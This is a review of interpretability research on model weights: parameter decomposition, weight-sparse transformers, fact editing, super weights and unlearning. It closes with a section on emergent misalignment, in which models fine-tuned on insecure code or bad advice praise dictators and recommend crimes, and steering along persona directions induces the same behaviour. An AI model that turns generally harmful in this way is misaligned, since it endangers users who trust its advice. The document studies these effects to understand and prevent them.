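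Parameter decomposition can also explain some of the attention patterns that Anthropic takes as given in its graphs. An attention head weights earlier tokens by how well their keys match the current token's query. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query part and a key part, both needed for nearly every token, that match most strongly when the earlier token is nearby. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts made little difference. This pair works across several heads, so someone studying the heads one at a time would see only pieces of the mechanism.

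### How the model gets from "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how it makes this prediction, the researchers adjusted the scores again to keep only the parts needed for it. An attribution graph of the 150 remaining parts has two main routes.

The first route starts at "princess". Two parts in the first MLP layer turn the word into a signal that is also active for female names, words about women, and some unrelated scientific text. Attention in the last layer carries the signal forward to "lost", where another part uses it to promote "her". When the researchers removed this part, the model's top prediction became "his". The query and key parts on this route are active on almost every token, so the signal seems to travel by a general mechanism for copying information from the previous token.

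The second route starts at "lost". Parts that respond to verbs activate parts in the third MLP layer, which make a pronoun more likely.

The researchers also pruned the graph without any adversarial or random removals. This left only six parts, which nearly match the strongest parts of the same two routes. Here is the probability of "her" with each set:

| What happens to the other parts | 150 parts kept | 6 parts kept |
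|---|---|---|
| All removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Reduced by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Reduced adversarially | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part version is much easier to read and also works for "The lady lost". But it predicts "her" more confidently than the model does, which suggests something is missing. The six parts are enough to promote "her", but they do not suppress the other parts that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else at once.

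For "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 parts reappear in the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six parts found for the prince, the model predicted "his". The researchers suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

A second example shows how badly the easier test can mislead. The model completes "< u , v" with ">", with a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second layer signals that a bracket is open, which helps to trigger a more specific search for it in the third. When the researchers removed the parts that write the second layer's attention output at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they removed the same parts from the pruned graph, with every other unneeded part already off, the probability stayed at almost 1, which on its own would suggest that the second layer's attention is irrelevant.

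### Editing how the model completes emoticons

If a part does a particular job, changing it should change that job and little else. The researchers tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They could not make it predict "o" after every colon, because colons have many other uses. But they found six parts in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere.

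They chose one of these parts, kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes:

new matrix = old matrix − UVᵀ + s × oVᵀ

Here o is the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely, and s sets the size and sign of the change. The edit worked, but it also changed some of the model's other predictions.

The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable adjustment to the existing weights. With only ten examples, LoRA disturbed the model less than the hand edit did near the emoticons, but more across the rest of the data. With 947 examples, it disturbed the model less in both places. The decomposition had selected LoRA's training examples, so the comparison was not entirely independent. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to it. The experiment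 supports their account of what the part reads and writes, but it does not show that decomposition is the best way to edit a model.

### What the attribution graphs leave unexplained

Bushnaq and colleagues stress that their graphs do not yet explain the model's computation. A graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

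The main gap is at the nonlinearities. If one part adds 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another subtracts 2, the neuron outputs 1. Removing the first part lowers the output by 1, but if the second part were already off, removing the first would lower it by 3. The effect of removing one part therefore depends on the other parts. An arrow based on gradients would give the first part a value of 3 either way, because it multiplies the part's contribution by the neuron's sensitivity to its input, which is 1 in both cases.

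A full explanation would have to describe how the parts combine at each neuron, as Yip and colleagues did for a pizza network. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun this work, and their preliminary results suggest that the parts combine more simply than they could have.

The definition of a simple part is also provisional. The method looks for a short description of the weights that matter for each input, which is not the same as a short description of what those weights compute. It assumes that a network uses different mechanisms for different inputs, and would not be able to separate mechanisms that were all in use on every input.

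### Narrower targets and larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a great deal of computing. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) therefore decompose only what matters for a chosen set of texts. Everything else goes into a catch-all part, which stays on for other texts. They tried this on Goodfire's four-layer model with CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 parts using about 7 per cent of the computing the full decomposition took. With only those parts, the model did about as well on CSS as before but very badly on everything else, often repeating "the" when given English.

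They also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings. In Python code, programmers usually shorten "numpy" to "np" and "pandas" to "pd", and the model had learned both abbreviations. Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of parts, each with one part for "numpy" and one for "pandas", and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then shortened "numpy" to "pd" and "pandas" to "np", while most of its other predictions hardly changed. It still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts.

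This is better evidence than the emoticon edit that the parts correspond to real connections in the model. The researchers predicted a specific new behaviour, the method was not trained to produce it, and these were the only two pairs they tried. They caution that short, memorised phrases are easy to edit.

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reported results from much larger models. Their method ties each part of a matrix to a feature in the activations, so that both switch on together. It trains the parts to reproduce the output of that matrix instead of the final output of the whole model. The researchers tested one matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B and one from Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, which have about 2 and 8 billion weights. An AI judge again tried to pick the odd passage out, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly:

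| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial parameter decomposition | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder treated as a weight decomposition | 29% | 60% |

The comparison suggests that the adversarial method may not scale well in its present form, although it comes from the developers of a competing method and covers only one matrix per model. Cao and colleagues do not train the parts to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, because those requirements had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Without these safeguards, it is less certain that readable parts reflect how the weights work. A transcoder is a special case of their method, so the distinction between splitting the weights and replacing them is less clear.

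Researchers decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and used the result to re-examine a well-known circuit, which completes sentences about two people by choosing the name that has not been repeated. The method used no information about the circuit, but it found parts that match the circuit's known steps. Removing one pair of these parts from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern expected at the corresponding step.

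### Training a model to have few connections

Another way to make weights readable is to train a new model with fewer nonzero weights. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The sparse models' circuits for simple Python tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

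One circuit closes a quoted string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, but not when they removed the circuit itself.

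Unlike the graph for "her", this diagram specifies the calculation itself, including what happens at the nonlinearities. However, the test of freezing everything else at once is open to the objection Bushnaq and colleagues raise, and the OpenAI researchers agree that this test is not a perfect measure of faithfulness.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and the model did begin to close long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

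Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers do not expect this approach to produce a leading model. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark shifted the ordinary model's prediction in the expected direction. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

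Even in a sparse model, most individual weights are hard to describe. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single MLP weights to zero, had an AI model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A rule is good if switching the weight on only where the rule applies recovers at least three quarters of the lost performance, and switching it on only where the rule does not apply recovers no more than a quarter.

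About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. For a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. These rules describe when a weight matters, such as near verbs like "called" and "shouted", but not what it contributes to the calculation.

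## Changing a fact in a model: does finding the right weights explain the behaviour?

Since 2022, researchers have been able to edit a language model's weights so that it says a landmark is in another city or a scientist has a different profession. These edits often work equally well in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, so a successful edit does not by itself show that the researchers found the weights that store the fact.

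### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- The clean run records all the activations, and the model predicts "Seattle".
- The corrupted run adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
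- The third run keeps the noise but puts back one activation from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. MLPs mattered much more than attention at that token. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

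To test whether the MLPs' weights store the facts, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one matrix W, which turns the activations of an MLP's neurons into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a memory that returns a value v, the output, when it receives a key k, the pattern of neuron activations for a subject. The update is

new W = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

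The first bracket is the difference between the desired output and the current output. The rest of the formula applies this correction in full to the key k while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur.

One edit changed Pierre Curie's area of work from physics to medicine. The key is the activation pattern at the end of his name, averaged over various short random texts placed before it. The value, v, is found by an automatic search for an output that makes the model produce "medicine" without changing much how it continues "Pierre Curie is a", so nobody has to know what the numbers in v mean.

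Suppose a tiny MLP has two neurons and two outputs, and the first output promotes "physics" and the second "medicine". Each output is 4 times the value of the matching neuron. If Curie's key is (1, 0), his output is (4, 0), which means physics. To change it to (0, 4), and assuming C treats all keys alike, ROME changes the first neuron's weight to "physics" from 4 to 0 and its weight to "medicine" from 0 to 4. A doctor with the key (0, 1) still gets (0, 4). But the output for a physicist with the key (0.8, 0.6) changes from (3.2, 2.4) to (0, 5.6), so the edit changes his field to medicine too. In a real model, C reduces this damage by steering the change away from directions that many subjects share.

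Before the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie worked with his wife on radiation research. Afterwards, it wrote that he worked with a fellow physician and, in response to a different prompt, credited him with the first vaccine. It still made its earlier mistake of describing Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer. After edits with two rival methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist.

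Across 7,500 such edits, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 96.4 per cent of reworded prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely than the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, near the layers identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

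### Editing works where tracing finds little

That agreement was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it held for individual facts. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already answered correctly. For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at nine layers, used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer, and scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability towards 1.

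In GPT-J, the size of a layer's tracing effect for a fact did little to predict how well editing that layer would change the fact. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and close to zero at most other layers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

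Edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from edits working poorly at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, including reworded prompts, and with other editing methods. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, and even there it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

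Both papers can be right, because tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the unedited model on a particular prompt, while editing finds a change that is sufficient to alter the output. Suppose the MLP in layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit makes the MLP in layer 15 add 5 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layer 6 still adds its 3. Tracing was correct about layer 6, even though the edit worked at layer 15. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

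*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. An MLP usually has many more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the directions in its activations have no effect on the rest of the model. Activations along some of these disconnected directions still differ from one subject to another. There are also dormant directions, along which activations could change the answer but normally stay the same whatever the subject.

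An intervention can link a disconnected direction to a dormant one. If we write the activations along these directions as a pair of numbers, in that order, the Eiffel Tower gives (1, 0) and the Colosseum gives (−1, 0). The second number, which is the one that can affect the output, is 0 for both. The intervention copies the Eiffel Tower's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) into the run on the Colosseum and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. The result is (0, 1). Because the second number is now 1, the model may place the Colosseum in Paris, although neither landmark activates the dormant direction by itself.

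Makelov and colleagues found directions like this for real facts in GPT-2 XL. Intervening along them often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part or copied the MLP's entire activation. They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction. A successful edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the edited weights held the fact.

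Newer work has not fully settled the disagreement about layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words in an order other than left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing Dream continued to work in layers beyond those that tracing identified. These are again comparisons across layers, so a high correlation does not mean that tracing could choose the best layer for a particular fact.

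Tracing has been more useful for choosing which token to edit at. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the importance of the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better when it edits at that token. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) also found, in two Llama 3 models, that editing there rather than at the last token of the prompt gave a better balance between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest.

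Restoring an activation also restores everything earlier layers contributed to it, so it can't distinguish a layer that supplies a fact from one that passes it on. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, therefore swapped weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four language models on facts about invented films, then ran the original models, switching in the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens.

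In a sentence about one actor starring alongside another, using the new weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer worked nearly as well as using them throughout. Using them everywhere except those two places brought accuracy close to zero. In some cases one of the two places was enough. The model can attach the film facts to the actor when it processes the name, or retrieve them just before answering, and Nief and colleagues located part of this later retrieval in MLPs in the final layers. This is much better evidence about weights than tracing gives, but it covers only facts learned in fine-tuning and doesn't explain how an MLP's weights turn one actor's name into another's.

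### The weight a model cannot do without

A weight can also be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights. They found a single "super weight", not the largest in the model, whose removal ruins the model's text.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
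|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Remove 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove the super weight but restore the activation it produces | 50.1% | 721 |

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between six equally likely tokens.

Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0 per cent. Ablation thus shows that the model can't produce this fact without the weight. But the weight is just as necessary for most other things the model does, so it would be odd to say that it stores anything about winter.

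The weight's role is partly understood. It sits in an early MLP, where it multiplies an already large neuron activation and adds the result to one entry of the residual stream. This entry becomes very large, and later layers carry it almost unchanged whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shrinks the entry by 75 per cent. Yu and colleagues found super weights in every model they list, usually no more than three per model and at most six.

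*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) had already described such activations. It found some that were 100,000 times larger than others, barely changed with the input, and worked like constants added to the calculation. They also draw attention towards their own tokens, often the first in the text. An attention head has to divide all its attention among the tokens, so when there is no useful information to collect, the excess can go to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations do not form when a model's design includes adjustable constants for the same purpose.

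*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traced the chain further back in Llama-2. Neuron 7890 in an early MLP responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and its outgoing weights channel the signal into a few entries of the residual stream, including number 2533. Yu and colleagues, using a different approach, list the connection from neuron 7890 to entry 2533 as the super weight for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2.

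The rest of the chain is less clear. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one number in the first token's residual stream in a small Llama 3 model, just before the MLP that creates the massive activations. This removed the massive activations, but the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell only from 0.89 to about 0.46. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) trained models with different settings and found that the size of the massive activations varied largely independently of how well the models predicted text. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, restoring the massive activation recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in some other way.

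A necessary weight is not always a good one to adjust. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a failed attempt to train only a model's super weights while freezing the rest. It used a looser definition of super weights that allowed between 100 and 8,192 of them.

### What an edit leaves behind

An edit can change a model's answer to one question without changing its answers to related ones. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. People who compared texts also found those from a ROME-edited model somewhat less fluent than those from a fine-tuned model.

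Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used stricter tests of whether an implanted fact affects the model's reasoning about related questions several steps away, whether it survives when someone challenges the model, and whether the model's activations represent it like a fact learned normally. Editing methods based on mechanistic work failed to implant facts this deeply. Fine-tuning on many invented documents that took the fact for granted doesn't require knowing where the model stores it, and it often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

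Erasing knowledge is a harder test than changing an answer. A company may have to remove someone's phone number from a model, and the number should stay inaccessible even if the question is reworded or the model is trained further. If an edit only overrides the old fact, as in the example with layers 6 and 15, the fact is still in the model and someone could recover it.

### The case for knowing the location

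Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to how tracing selects components. A method that scores components by their effect on the final answer tends to pick those that extract a fact and put it into the form the prompt requires. Changing these leaves the fact available to other components. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the earlier layers that look up the fact.

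Their main experiment used facts about which sports athletes play, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. Where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, the model was apparently adding the sport to its representation of the athlete. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport, and compared the results with those from the same training applied elsewhere in the model.

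Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the alternatives by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back up to 63 per cent of the forgotten facts in models whose edited components were chosen by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent in models with edited lookup layers. Editing randomly chosen MLPs did not work as well, so the advantage of the lookup layers didn't come just from editing MLPs. That advantage was much smaller when the task was to change the facts about every athlete in a sport at once.

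Nobody knows for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so when an edit fails, it is hard to tell whether the location or the editing method was wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued training models with 1 and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own 5 per cent of the weights involved, chosen at random. They then used existing methods to try to erase the details of three groups.

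The researchers scored each method by how well its changes distinguished the weights that held the targeted details from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it had almost stopped the model from revealing the addresses. A simple method given the locations of the correct weights scored 0.915. It also best resisted an attack in which the researchers trained the models further on other people's details and then repeatedly prompted them for the erased addresses. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

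This is strong evidence that a correct location can make erasure more durable. The successful method specified which weights to change but not what they compute, so the result doesn't show that an explanation is necessary. Boglioni and colleagues accept that an ordinary model may spread its knowledge too widely for anyone to find such a location. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that nobody would need to search for it later.

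Even a known location may not be the best place to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also trained invented facts into known sets of weights. They identified the right set nearly perfectly, scoring 0.981 on the same scale. But the set that stored a fact was the better one to change for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. A LoRA adjustment did better for 35 of the 36. Qian and colleagues therefore choose weights by predicting how the planned update will affect the target and everything else. On *LACUNA*'s models, this beat the existing methods they compared it with in all six tests using two common erasure objectives.

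Other results are also mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model erased knowledge as effectively as changing carefully located ones. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes knowledge of particular people from models that handle both images and text, treats whether a layer is involved in recall and whether it is a good place to edit as separate questions. It combines causal tracing with a test that transplants weights between models, and finds that the layers chosen this way matter for removing knowledge of one person without harming the rest.

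Nearly all of these experiments concern facts that link a subject to an object, such as a person to a profession. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers favour such facts because they are easy to edit and score. Researchers don't yet know whether skills and behavioural habits are stored in a model's weights in a similar way.

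## A fine-tuned model that turned harmful: from training data to weights to behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can also make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Most editing experiments change single facts, whereas this fine-tuning changes a general habit. Researchers also know an unusual amount about where the habit came from. They have the training examples, can subtract the old weights from the new ones, and can measure how often the model gives harmful answers. They still have to explain how the examples led to that change in the weights, and how the change produces the answers.

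### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to code, and a second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish did not count.

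*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The rate also depends on the model. The 20 per cent figure is for OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports 4.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

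*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The educational version is the more informative control because the model learned to write the same flawed code, but the answers implied something different about their author. However, Nadaf did not find this contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

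Many later studies train models on bad advice instead of code, because it has a stronger effect. Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), released datasets of harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Models with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on this kind of advice, gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time and stayed coherent 99 per cent of the time.

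### Activations: features for a toxic character

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original model. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They steered the model with each of these features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. Ten of them had an especially strong effect on misalignment.

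The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concern sarcasm.

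The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features that represent such characters. Because those features affect answers on every subject, the model becomes harmful in general.

Measuring the toxic persona feature can also reveal a change in the model before it shows in behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5 per cent bad data. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

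Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. In Google's Gemma 3, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers, but only about a fifth of the features whose descriptions looked relevant did so. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature causes the behaviour.

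Nadaf tested whether such directions are necessary. He had Qwen2.5-14B read identical replies twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave him a small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning had taken place. He then fine-tuned the model while removing those directions from its activations:

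| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune normally | 27.7% |
| Remove the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Add the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

Removing random directions instead made no difference. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, which makes the result harder to interpret. Nadaf also tried removing the persona directions from the gradients that update the weights, which had no effect. So a direction that controls the behaviour in the activations does not identify the weight changes responsible for it.

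Researchers disagree about whether there is one such direction. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad advice have very similar misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, confirmed this for medical and financial advice, with a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction, but found a similarity of −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical-advice model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing an insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 per cent.

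Li and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning simply gives the model an evil character. Their fine-tuned models were more harmful on prompts that resembled the training data. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

### Weights: one adapter of rank one

The change in the weights can be very small. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, by adding a single rank-one LoRA adapter to one matrix. The adapter has fewer than 20,000 trainable numbers. Like each rank-one part in parameter decomposition, it reads one direction and writes another, so everything the model learned from thousands of examples passes through one number per token.

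A list of the adapter's numbers describes this change in full, but it does not explain the behaviour because it does not show how the original 14 billion weights turn the added direction into harmful answers.

Turner and colleagues also reported that the adapter's direction turned sharply during training, around the time the model became misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment with a rank-one adapter in Qwen2.5-14B, then alternated the training data between risky and safe financial advice. They saw a sharp turn after about 200 steps of the first phase but not in the later phases, so the turn is not a reliable sign that behaviour is changing.

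Rao and colleagues' first results also suggested that 40 examples of safe advice could reverse the model's misalignment and protect it against further bad advice. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, they could make the model misaligned again.

A larger adapter can produce less misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks, where a higher rank allows a more complicated change. The model gave misaligned answers 10.4 per cent of the time at rank 1, 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 per cent at rank 32 and 1.3 per cent at rank 64. When they trained all the weights, the rate was about 0.3 per cent.

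They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity for a mechanism specific to insecure code, so training strengthens a harmful persona that the model already has. Their measurements of the weights support this. At rank 32, the weight change from an adapter trained on insecure code aligned with the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for an adapter trained on secure code and 1.4 times when they trained all the weights on insecure code.

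This account does not fit every result. Smaller Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code showed no peak at low rank. Training all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice made about 22 per cent of its answers misaligned, and GPT-4o became misaligned when OpenAI fine-tuned all its weights on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice is already closer to general harmfulness, so the model becomes generally harmful whatever its capacity. They offer the same explanation for GPT-4o and insecure code, but they could not measure the distance in that model.

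*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different account, in which fine-tuning wears away the model's safety training. Drake and Eberstadt also measured this, and found that all their fine-tuned versions of the safety-trained model, including those trained on secure code, had moved back towards the model from before safety training by a similar amount. The secure-code models behaved well, so this movement cannot by itself explain the misalignment.

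### Why training finds the general solution

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by becoming harmful only about medicine. A simple calculation shows why training may not produce that result. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two numbers, g and n, which both start at 0:

harmfulness of answers about medicine = 2g + n

harmfulness of other answers = 2g

The factor of 2 reflects an assumption that the model can become harmful in general more easily than it can become harmful about one subject. The training examples are all about medicine and require a harmfulness of 10. Changing g has twice the effect of changing n, so gradient descent moves g twice as fast and stops at g = 4 and n = 2. Answers about medicine then have a harmfulness of 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and answers about everything else have 8. The narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 10, fits the examples equally well but requires more than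 twice as large a change overall.

Soligo and colleagues studied this in real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) and found that the general solution has a lower loss, is more stable and is easier to reach than the narrow one. Ordinary training does not produce a narrowly harmful model, but they could produce one by penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects.

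Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only the schedule that sets the size of the training steps over time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules. No run behaved much better than another at the same or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid, although the researchers tested schedules on only one model and dataset.

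Drake and Eberstadt measured the pull towards the harmful persona more directly. Before fine-tuning, they moved the model's activations slightly along the persona direction and recorded how the loss on the training examples changed. The loss fell at a rate of 0.52 for insecure code and 0.37 for secure code, and hardly changed along a random direction. Most of the pull is therefore not specific to insecure code. After they trained all the weights on insecure code, moving along the persona direction made almost no difference to the loss, which suggests that the persona no longer helped the model write such code.

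Misalignment depends on the format of the training examples as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Using code format instead of advice format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average.

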